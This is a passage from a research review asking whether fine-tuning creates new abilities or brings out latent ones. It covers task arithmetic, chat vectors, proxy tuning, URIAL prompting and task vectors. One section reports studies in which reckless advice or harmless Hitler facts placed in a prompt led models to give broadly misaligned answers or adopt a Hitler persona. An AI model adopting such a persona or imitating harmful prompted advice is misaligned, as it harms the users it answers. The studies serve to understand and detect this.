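θ(base) + τ = θ(base) + θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base) = θ(fine-tuned).

Recovery is therefore 100% whatever the fine-tuning did, even if the model memorised a table of random words. So the result can't show whether a feature is new. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) noted the identity when they introduced this kind of arithmetic in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They called τ a task vector, but it shares only its name with in-context task vectors.

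"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested both adding and subtracting weight differences. Adding the differences for two image tasks to one model kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight difference from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while subtracting a random difference of the same size left it at 4.8%. Subtraction produces a model that is neither the base nor the fine-tuned one, so the test isn't circular. Since toxicity fell below the base model's own level, the weight difference must affect something that the base model was already using to write toxic text. But this test works only for behaviours that the base model already shows to some degree, which excludes the hard cases.

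Adding a scaled-down τ to the base model no longer gives exactly the fine-tuned model, but this doesn't make the test much stricter, because even half of τ contains every change that fine-tuning made, in the same proportions.

### Why a weight edit can do more than a vector

Suppose a layer receives two numbers (h₁, h₂), where h₂ is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The base model's layer keeps the first number and discards the second, so its output is (h₁, 0). A harmful request (1, 1) and a harmless one (1, −1) both become (1, 0). Adding the constant vector (0, 1) turns both into (1, 1). No constant vector can separate them, because it shifts both outputs by the same amount.

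Now suppose fine-tuning changed the layer's weights so that τ contributes (0, h₂). The outputs become (1, 1) and (1, −1). If a later layer triggers refusal whenever the second number is positive, the vector makes the model refuse both requests, but the weight edit makes it refuse only the harmful one.

In a transformer, the residual stream also carries h₂ past this layer, so a constant vector could still work if a later frozen layer already uses h₂. But adding τ can make the model use h₂ even if no layer did before. A successful weight edit is therefore much weaker evidence that the base model already had the necessary computation than successful steering is.

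Some weight edits are equivalent to steering. Adding a constant vector to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, which is added to the output whatever the input. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) proposes a way to turn steering vectors into weight changes without fine-tuning. If such an edit brings out a trait, the result is closer to that of a steering test, because the information came from a steering vector rather than a fine-tuned model.

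### The chat vector

Adding τ to a different model is not circular, since no fine-tuned version of the receiving model went into it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the weights of LLaMA 2 from those of its chat version. They added this difference to LLaMA 2 models that had undergone further pretraining in other languages. Their main receiving model had 13 billion parameters and had read another 3.1 billion tokens of text, in Traditional Chinese. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 translated questions out of 10, and GPT-3.5 judged the safety of responses to a separate set of prompts:

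| Steps after LLaMA 2's original pretraining | Answer score | Unsafe responses to prompts about insults |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then the chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% |
| Chinese pretraining, then Chinese fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% |
| Chinese pretraining, Chinese fine-tuning, then the chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% |
| Original chat training, then Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% |

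On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the chat vector lowered the average toxicity rating from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Chinese fine-tuning lowered it to 0.09. The evidence on dialogue is a single example. The Chinese fine-tuning data contained no multi-turn conversations, but with the chat vector added, the fine-tuned model recalled a phrase the user had asked it to remember. Huang and colleagues give no answer score for the receiving model with neither fine-tuning nor the vector, so R can't be calculated for the first row.

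The transfer shows that the original and receiving models share a weight layout that τ can act on. It also suggests that τ changes how the model handles features common to both languages, because the receiving model with τ added answered 92.5% of the questions in Chinese. It does not show that the receiving model already had the behaviour, because if chat training had built an entirely new mechanism for following instructions, τ would have carried it into the Chinese model.

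The vector also made the model answer in English, and scaling could not separate this from following instructions. After Huang and colleagues added the vector to Chinese-LLaMA, a version from other developers, only 20.9% of responses to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9%, but the answer score fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe responses to prompts about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%.

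### What the receiving model has to share

Suppose the receiving model in the two-number example stores the same information in the opposite order. A harmful request is now (1, 1) and a harmless one (−1, 1), and the layer discards the first number and passes on the second. The model behaves exactly as before. But τ still adds the second number to the output, so both outputs become (0, 2) and the edit fails to distinguish the requests. A transfer can therefore fail just because the two models' weights are arranged differently. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) uses symmetries of this general kind to align models before transferring a reasoning τ.

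Models that share a pretrained ancestor usually avoid the problem. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), weight arithmetic implicitly relies on linear mode connectivity, meaning that a model's error stays fairly low along the straight line between two sets of weights. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) extends weight arithmetic to diffusion language models, which generate text differently. In that paper, the receiving model and the weight difference come from the same pretrained model.

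Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, exchanged weight differences between Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. MATH is the larger set that MATH500 comes from, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Where τ and the base model have the same version number, the score is that of Meta's own Instruct model:

| Test | Base model | No τ | τ from Llama 3.0 | τ from Llama 3.1 |
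|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Llama 3.0 | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| IFEval | Llama 3.0 | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| IFEval | Llama 3.1 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

On MATH, replacing the base model changes the score by one to six points, while replacing τ changes it by 16 to 20. Most of the difference between the two Instruct models therefore comes from fine-tuning. But the scores would be the same whether the later fine-tuning taught new mathematics or was better at bringing out mathematics that both base models knew.

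*Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for tool use. Adding the Llama 3.0 difference to the 8B Llama 3.1 base model raised its score on the API-Bank test from 24.8 to 51.9. That is close to Llama 3.0 Instruct's 48.9 and far below Llama 3.1 Instruct's 82.1. The researchers say that models normally learn to call tools only after pretraining. If so, the transfer worked because τ supplied the ability, and the base model did not need to have it already.

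They also report that the 70B model with the transferred difference reaches about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance. This figure is a ratio of final scores, not recovery. Calculating recovery requires the base scores, which can be misleading. On GSM8K, the 70B base model scored 1.3% and the 8B base model 50.0%, which must reflect how the models responded to the test format more than their ability to do arithmetic.

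### Which checkpoint supplies the mathematics?

A controlled experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closer to separating what τ brings from what the receiving model supplies. They fine-tuned five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics data and exchanged the weight differences. Between the third checkpoint and the fourth, pretraining had moved from general web text to selected data that included more science and mathematics. These are GSM8K accuracies for the last three:

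| Receiving checkpoint | No τ | τ from end of general pretraining | τ from middle of specialised pretraining | Its own fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 24.4 | 60.4 | 22.6 | 60.4 |
| Middle of specialised pretraining | 64.5 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| End of specialised pretraining | 65.5 | 70.3 | 77.1 | 75.5 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the receiving model is capable and its weights are close to those of the model that τ came from. Distance alone can't explain the results in the first two rows, because the same two checkpoints are used in both. Adding the earlier τ raised the later model's score by about four points, while adding the later τ slightly lowered the earlier model's.

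A plausible explanation is that the later τ contains less mathematics. Specialised pretraining had already raised accuracy to 64.5%, so fine-tuning added only about 11 points and could build on computations that the earlier checkpoint lacked. If so, much of the later fine-tuned model's ability comes from its base model. The experiment doesn't prove this, since specialised pretraining may also have rearranged the weights in ways that harm transfer in one direction more than the other. Adding the differences from the two earliest checkpoints to the fourth checkpoint reduced its accuracy from 64.5% to between 26% and 28%.

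The first row also shows why a failed transfer is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Adding the later τ did not improve the checkpoint's accuracy, but fine-tuning the checkpoint itself on the same data raised it to 60.4%.

### Reasoning by subtraction

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate what RL adds to reasoning. They took two Qwen2.5 models trained on the same GSM8K problems, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RL, and subtracted the supervised model's weights from the RL model's. They then added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct, which was already a chat model. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) applies a similar method to Japanese models.

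Adding τ to the 1.5B model raised GSM8K accuracy from 45.1% to 47.7%, and to 50.0% when the prompt also said "Think step by step". Zbeeb and colleagues did not test the original model with that instruction, so it's unclear how much of the second increase required τ. Each result comes from a single run, and with about 1,300 test problems, a gain of 2.6 points could be due to chance. Subtracting τ had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 33.4%. But they didn't report a control with a random difference of the same size, which Ilharco and colleagues used to rule out general damage.

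Even a large and reliable gain from adding τ would not show that the receiving model could already reason in the new way. A τ from RL training can contain new detectors for mistakes or new links from those detectors to backtracking, and adding it would give these to the receiving model.

### How far can researchers compress the difference?

Compression limits how much information τ can bring. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept only the sign of each change. For each weight matrix, they replaced τ with

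α · sign(τ),

where α is initially the average size of the changes in that matrix. They then adjusted the values of α so that the compressed model's output scores matched the fine-tuned model's on 800 short passages of web text.

Adding this compressed τ to Llama 2 7B raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 38.96 to 44.95, compared with 45.32 for the chat model. Its GSM8K score rose from 13.57 to 20.24, compared with 22.74 for the chat model. The compressed τ therefore recovered 94% of the chat model's gain over the base model on TruthfulQA and 73% on GSM8K. Approximating τ with rank-16 matrices worked much worse and gave a GSM8K score of 5.05, below the base model's.

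The "One Bit" in the paper's full title, which says a fine-tune "May Only Be Worth One Bit", means one bit per weight. Llama 2 7B has about 6.5 billion weights in the compressed matrices, so the signs of the weight changes take up roughly 800 megabytes. One constant vector per layer, at 16 bits per number, would need only about 2 million bits, some 3,000 times less. The signs can encode plenty of new computation, so the result shows that the exact size of each change matters little. It doesn't show that the base model already had the chat model's abilities. A successful edit of a few thousand bits would be much stronger evidence of that.

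Allowing more bits brings back the original problem. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extends the method to several bits per change and notes that, as the number of bits grows, the result approaches the fine-tuned model.

The choice of test matters here too, because a compressed τ can match the fine-tuned model on multiple-choice tests while preserving very little of what fine-tuning changed. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) gives each row or column its own scale. On five multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-14B averaged 71.71 with the compressed difference and 71.34 with the full one. But base models often do well on such tests. In the *BitDelta* results, Llama 2 7B averaged 60.53 on a similar set, and its chat version averaged slightly less, at 59.81.

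### Adding differences in output scores

Proxy tuning leaves the base model's weights alone and changes its output scores, the numbers that a model converts into next-token probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, calculated

s(large base) + s(small fine-tuned) − s(small base)

for every possible next token.

A difference in scores is closely related to a difference in weights. When the weight difference τ is small, fine-tuning changes the log probability of a token v by approximately τ · ∇log P(v), where the gradient ∇ measures how the base model's log probability responds to each weight. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses this approximation to link score differences to the chat vector. In proxy tuning, though, both the weight difference and the gradient belong to the small model, not the large one,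 because two small models compute the correction at every token.

Liu, Han and colleagues used the 7B versions of Llama 2 to guide the 70B base model and report that this closed 88% of the gap to the 70B chat model over five measures. Three of them show how much the small chat model could do on its own:

| Model | Preferred answers (AlpacaFarm) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
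| 70B base | 3.7% | 9.6% | 42.3% |
| 7B chat, alone | 82.5% | 23.0% | 55.9% |
| 70B base with proxy tuning | 88.0% | 32.0% | 59.2% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 68.3% |

By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap, so most of the 88% doesn't depend on the large base model. Adding the large model does improve some results, such as by nine further points on GSM8K, but it sometimes lowered programming scores. A 7B model specialised in Python solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark within ten attempts, while the 13B base model guided by it solved only 65.7%.

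In another experiment, Liu, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the small model to write its final answer after four hash signs. More than 99.7% of the guided large models' answers then followed this format. If proxy tuning counted as an allowed intervention, the format would not count as new to the large model, even though only the small model had learned it.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the requirement that the models share a vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, guided by a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models, consistently did better than both the Llama base model alone and the small fine-tuned model alone. The comparison with the small model is essential because only the improvement over it can be credited to the large base model.

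Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) developed much the same method, emulated fine-tuning, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. It uses log probabilities. If all the models are the same size, the two base terms cancel and the formula returns the fine-tuned model, so the method is circular in the same way as adding the full τ.

In one of their examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the large base model gives "1955" a probability of 0.60, "Paris" 0.35 and "Beijing" 0.05. The question calls for a place, and fine-tuning the small model multiplies its probability of "1955" by 0.1 and that of each city by 1.9. Applying these factors to the large model's probabilities gives 0.06, 0.665 and 0.095, so "Paris" has about 81% of the total. The shift from a year to a city comes from fine-tuning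 the small model, but the large base model already favoured the correct city over the other one.

Mitchell and colleagues measured this division of labour by setting the small fine-tuned model's score to 0% and the large fine-tuned model's to 100%. Guiding a large base model with the small fine-tuned and base models achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy, as judged by GPT-4. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned model. Because the gain counts only accuracy beyond what the small fine-tuned model achieved alone, it is good evidence that the large base models already had many of the facts and could state them. It doesn't show whether they could have inferred what the user wanted without a fine-tuned model's guidance.

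## Can a prompt make a base model behave like its fine-tuned version?

Prompting changes only the text that the base model reads, so it requires no weights, activations or output scores from a fine-tuned model. Prompting experiments help test the superficial alignment hypothesis. *LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If the hypothesis is right, a prompt that demonstrates the format should bring out most of the assistant's behaviour.

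The original evidence came from fine-tuning a model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. That model's answers tended to be better than those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much fine-tuning data. But 1,000 long answers contain plenty of information, and training can change every weight to fit them. A short prompt is a stricter test of what the base model can already do, because it adds much less information and leaves the weights unchanged.

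### Which words does fine-tuning change?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first looked for where a base model and its fine-tuned version disagree on the next token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 instructions, using its most likely token at each step. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the instruction and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of cases and in its top three in 92.2%.

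The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Hello", "Thank" and "However", while the facts in the answers tended to come from tokens that the base model also ranked first. The two models' choices differed most near the start of an answer. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results. Lin and colleagues took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. An 8% disagreement rate means about 16 disagreements in 200 tokens, and the token exchanges with RL-trained models showed that a few tokens can redirect a whole answer. The comparison doesn't capture this effect because the base model always continues text that the chat model wrote. Some of the tokens the models disagree on, such as "cannot" and "sorry", can also determine whether a model refuses a request.

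### Three examples in place of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues then tried to produce the assistant's behaviour with a prompt alone. Their method, URIAL, puts the same system prompt and three worked examples before every instruction. Each example answer acknowledges the question, covers the points in detail, and ends with a summary that includes safety warnings. On the researchers' own set of 1,000 instructions, base models with URIAL matched or surpassed Mistral 7B Instruct and the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

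This result did not hold up well on other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both answers out of 10. They compared nine base models with their developers' fine-tuned versions. These are five of the pairs:

| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Fine-tuned, first answer | Fine-tuned, follow-up |
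|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the fine-tuned versions only on first answers from Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which were in the original study. Its follow-up scores are low partly because none of the prompt's examples contains a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues added one to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though Mistral 7B v0.2's barely improved.

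Much of URIAL's apparent success also came from how the researchers sampled the answers. They always took the most likely token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples at all, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. A fair estimate of recovery therefore has to start from the base model under the same settings:

| First answers | No examples | URIAL | URIAL plus three chosen examples | Fine-tuned | R for URIAL | R with chosen examples |
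|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.52 | 6.99 | 7.43 | 8.06 | 31% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.25 | 6.95 | 7.81 | 8.27 | 35% | 77% |

The gain from the three extra examples is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the examples that most improved the MT-Bench score itself. When they instead added random examples from a high-quality dataset, scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples and remained below those of the fine-tuned models.

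Zhao and colleagues also found that showing only URIAL's three answers, without their questions, worked almost as well as the full prompt. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered Mistral's score from 6.99 to 5.04, well below its score with no examples. The base models therefore seem to have needed little instruction in how answers relate to questions, but they copied mismatched pairings when the prompt contained them.

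Official fine-tuned models have far more training data than any prompt can hold, so the researchers also fine-tuned base models on the same examples they put in the prompt. With high-quality data, the two methods gave nearly identical first answers. Fine-tuning did much better on follow-ups, where the prompted models sometimes scored below the base model.

### Newer base models and a budget in bits

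Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the hypothesis has been hard to settle because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They replace these terms with the length of a computer program. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the complexity is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches δ on T when it can use θ.

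On this account, adaptation is superficial if the task is hard without the model but a short program is enough with it. This closely matches the criterion for new features if the allowed interventions are all programs up to a certain length and the threshold is δ. A program can contain a prompt, training examples or adapter weights, so the three kinds of intervention can be compared by length. The model is used to compress the text, and a token to which it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, or three bits for a probability of one in eight.

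The researchers tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo 3, all released in 2025. The unadapted base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program raised OLMo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of similar length raised the 7B model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, including URIAL, but their gains were modest. With more bits, training on a few examples did better, and the best results required adapter weights. For OLMo 3 7B, reaching the best score took about 5 million bits on GSM8K and about 25 million on IFEval. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved results little further.

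Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Part of that gain may have come from GSM8K and IFEval training data that the developers included in post-training. Still, prompting recovered only some of what fine-tuning achieved in these models, as in the older ones.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It defines superficial knowledge as what a base model can gain from changes to its final linear layer. These changes were enough for safety and for reducing toxic text, but left a gap on mathematics and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this intervention is neither short nor effective compared with the alternatives, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about whether the base model had the ability.

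Recovery also depends on the behaviour. Gröger and colleagues put four examples of a trait or transformation in the prompt and compared the gain with that of a LoRA trained on 160 answers. Their results for the three purely pretrained models, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Traits, prompt | Traits, LoRA | R | Transformations, prompt | Transformations, LoRA | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
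| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.66 | 85% | 0.62 | 0.95 | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 87% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.16 | 0.58 | 28% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 55% |

For two of the four traits, the score measures word overlap with a particular set of answers. A prompted model that talks like a pirate but uses different words from those answers can therefore score badly, so the trait scores probably understate what the prompts achieved.

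### Very weak training

A base model may fail to follow instructions because it can't match answers to instructions, or because it can but gives all such answers too little probability. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) separates these possibilities with training that leaves out most of what instruction tuning normally teaches.

Response tuning trained the base model on the 1,030 answers from *LIMA* with every instruction deleted. Single-task tuning kept the instructions but used one narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles. Another language model compared each tuned model's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning and chose the better answer, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

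| Training | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The models trained only on poems still wrote ordinary prose when asked for something unlike a poem. The poems can't have taught them to answer such requests, so that ability must have come from pretraining. The OLMo results make it unlikely that the ability came from instruction data deliberately added to pretraining, because OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any.

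Hewitt and colleagues went further and did no training. They wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the base model's probability for each token by the probability that the rules gave it. The rules gradually make the answer more likely to end, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. Llama 2 7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules are the same for every instruction, so the ability to fit the answer to the instruction must come from the base model.

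The researchers also checked whether base models give the correct answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction. Llama 2 7B did so in 80.4% of cases before instruction tuning and 77.4% afterwards. This result is weaker than the win rates because a model can often favor the correct answer just by matching the topic. After a question about tiramisu, even a model that can't follow instructions would give a tiramisu recipe a higher probability than a biography.

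Together, these results support the hypothesis for basic instruction following better than URIAL does, but they don't show that it holds for everything an assistant does. With the rules, Llama still fell far short of its instruction-tuned version, which was itself tuned on only about 1,000 examples.

### Emergent misalignment from examples in a prompt

Prompts can also reproduce some of the broad effects of narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, did not find it when they put up to 256 examples of insecure code in the prompt. Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in a prompt, and Liu, Wang and colleagues examined which part of such a prompt causes the misalignment in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026).

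Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 questions on mostly unrelated subjects. The same advice appeared either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. A second model scored each response for alignment and coherence, and the researchers counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned. With the financial advice, the rate was 30.6% for earlier answers and 0.6% for documents. With the sports advice, it was 32.3% and 0.8%. The difference persisted on the 35 questions furthest from both subjects, and people who labelled a sample without knowing which format was used found a similar difference.

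The harmful documents caused misalignment only when the prompt also told the model to continue their style and attitude. In a test with one set of financial advice, adding this instruction raised the misalignment rate from zero to 68%. The same instruction had no effect when the documents contained safe advice.

Grok 4.1 showed a smaller version of the effect, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several open models also failed to show it consistently, even with 128 examples. All these models had already had post-training, so, as in the steering experiments, a success can't show that the broad misbehaviour comes from pretraining. The researchers did not fine-tune Gemini on the same advice, so recovery can't be calculated. They also point out that the result could be ordinary instruction following, with the model giving harmful answers because it was asked to imitate them.

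In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with individually harmless questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and taste in music, without naming him. After about ten facts, the model usually identified itself as Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74.

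Prompting failed with three other datasets from earlier fine-tuning experiments, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds. Even 90 examples produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt can only bring out a persona that pretraining made familiar and coherent. Fine-tuning may be able to build one from weaker associations, or may shift the model towards it more strongly than 90 examples do.

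### Do prompts and steering act on the same thing?

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats prompting and steering as two ways to change how strongly a model favours a concept. Berczi and colleagues extend this idea to fine-tuning and add the contributions on a logarithmic scale:

log odds of a persona = starting value + effect of fine-tuning + effect of the prompt.

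For example, suppose the odds of a persona start at 1 to 1,000 and each fact multiplies them by about 3.2. Six facts bring the odds to about even, and ten bring them to about 100 to 1. The behaviour changes suddenly even though the evidence accumulates steadily, much as in the Llama experiment. In the paper on belief dynamics, steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shifted the curve relating the model's behaviour to the number of examples, as the theory predicts.

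The equation describes how strongly each intervention affects the output. Two interventions can add up in this way even if they act on different internal features, so showing that prompts and steering vectors act on the same feature requires evidence from inside the model.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, provided such evidence by turning a prompt into a vector. In a simple version of the method, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →" and records a middle layer's activation at the last arrow. The experimenter then gives the model "Chile →" without any examples and inserts the recorded activation at the arrow. If the model answers "Santiago", the vector has conveyed the task and not the answer, because Chile was not in the original prompt.

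*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts the extraction of a task vector as successful if the model does much better than it would without examples and nearly as well as with them. Todd and colleagues developed a related method, function vectors, at about the same time. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), how these vectors form and encode a task is still poorly understood.

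When the method works in a base model, the vector comes from that model's own activations, as with a refusal vector extracted from a base model. Success therefore meets even the strict reading of the criterion, at least for how the model represents the task.

A single vector does not always capture what a prompt does. Gröger and colleagues averaged the change that four examples made to the activations, then added only this average when the model answered a question without examples. The average kept 64% of the examples' gain on traits and 46% on transformations, compared with 87% and 89% for the shared part of a LoRA. A model with examples in its prompt can attend to them for each new question, which may explain why more of their effect varies with the input than a LoRA's does.

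Prompts can also fail where a constant vector succeeds. For the arbitrary cipher and lookup table, a prompt with all 26 entries and four worked examples improved the average score by only 0.02, compared with 0.68 for a trained shift adapter. The prompt contained all the necessary information, but the models mostly did not apply it.

### The same behaviour by a different route

A prompted base model and a fine-tuned one can behave alike for different internal reasons. Gröger and colleagues checked for this by comparing the average change that examples in the prompt make to the activations with the constant part of what a LoRA adds. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular. In each part of the network, their typical cosine similarity was at most 0.04 for traits and transformations, and at most 0.09 for the cipher and lookup table. The LoRA and the shift adapter, both trained, agreed much more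 closely in the late layers, with similarities between 0.52 and 0.84. The researchers conclude that prompting produces similar behaviour through different internal changes.

The near-zero figure overstates the difference, because the prompt's vector is the total change at a layer, including what earlier layers contributed, while the LoRA's vector is only what the LoRA adds at that layer. When Gröger and colleagues compared the total changes from both, the similarity started low but reached about 0.4 to 0.5 in the late layers for traits and transformations. On four ordinary tasks, including sorting news articles by topic, it rose from about zero in the earliest layers to 0.74 in the last ones.

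This convergence doesn't show that the two interventions use the same feature either. If both make the model answer "Bonjour", the last layers must favour that word in both cases, whatever happened in earlier layers.

A prompt and fine-tuning can change a model's activations in perpendicular directions whether or not they use the same feature. Suppose a and b are two coordinates of a layer's activations, and the next layer has a feature that makes the model write in French whenever a + b is greater than 0.5. A prompt changes (a, b) from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and fine-tuning changes it from (0, 0) to (0, 1). These changes are perpendicular, but both activate the same French feature. In another model, a and b could lead to French through separate features. The cosine between the changes would be zero in both models, so it can't distinguish between them.

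The removal experiments are slightly more informative. When Gröger and colleagues subtracted the average change from the prompted models, none of the gain on traits or transformations remained. When they removed the shared part of the LoRA, 43% of the gain on traits and 62% of the gain on transformations remained. This suggests that the LoRA has a second way to produce the behaviour, but subtracting a random vector of the same size from the prompted models also removed about 85% of the gain. Most of the loss in the prompted models may therefore have come from the size of the subtracted vector.

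A behaviour isn't new relative to prompts of a given length if a prompt of that length makes the base model produce it on new inputs. If three examples make a base model answer questions helpfully, the model can already interpret the questions, find the relevant facts and write the answers. The examples may add some information, but the same three examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 different questions.

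Similar behavior doesn't show that the base model already had a particular feature of the fine-tuned model. For instance, a prompted base model might correct false statements by imitating the examples in its prompt, without using the false-statement direction found in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The URIAL studies compared outputs, which can't show whether a model used such a feature. The same limitation applies to the finding that an introductory text made Pythia refuse every harmful request.

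To test for the feature itself, researchers would have to measure activity along the feature's direction in the prompted base model and then remove that direction. As a control, they would also remove random directions of the same size. If the model still corrects false statements without the feature's direction, it can do so in some other way, and the feature could still be new.

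## When does successful elicitation fail to show that the feature was already there?

A successful elicitation is evidence about the base model only if the intervention could not have supplied the behaviour itself. An experimenter who may change every weight can elicit anything that fine-tuning produces, so nothing would count as new. Prompts and added vectors leave the weights alone, but they can also supply behaviour. Several theorems show that, given a long enough prompt or a wide enough network, a model with fixed weights can compute functions that it never learned.

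### A prompt can be a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single transformer can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt. There is a finite transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a finite prompt π with

readout(Γ(π followed by x)) = φ(x) for every input x.

The same transformer is used for all functions, and the prompt does not change with the input. "Readout" is a simple procedure that extracts the answer from the transformer's output text.

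The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine can move along a tape, write a symbol, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, and halt. Five instructions are enough to flip a bit:

0. If the current symbol is 1, go to instruction 3.
1. Write 1.
2. Halt.
3. Write 0.
4. Halt.

The transformer runs the program by writing out each step and working out the machine's current state from that text. It needs to write these steps because a transformer that must answer at once cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. With the written steps, a calculation that takes a standard machine t steps takes the transformer at most a constant times t log t steps.

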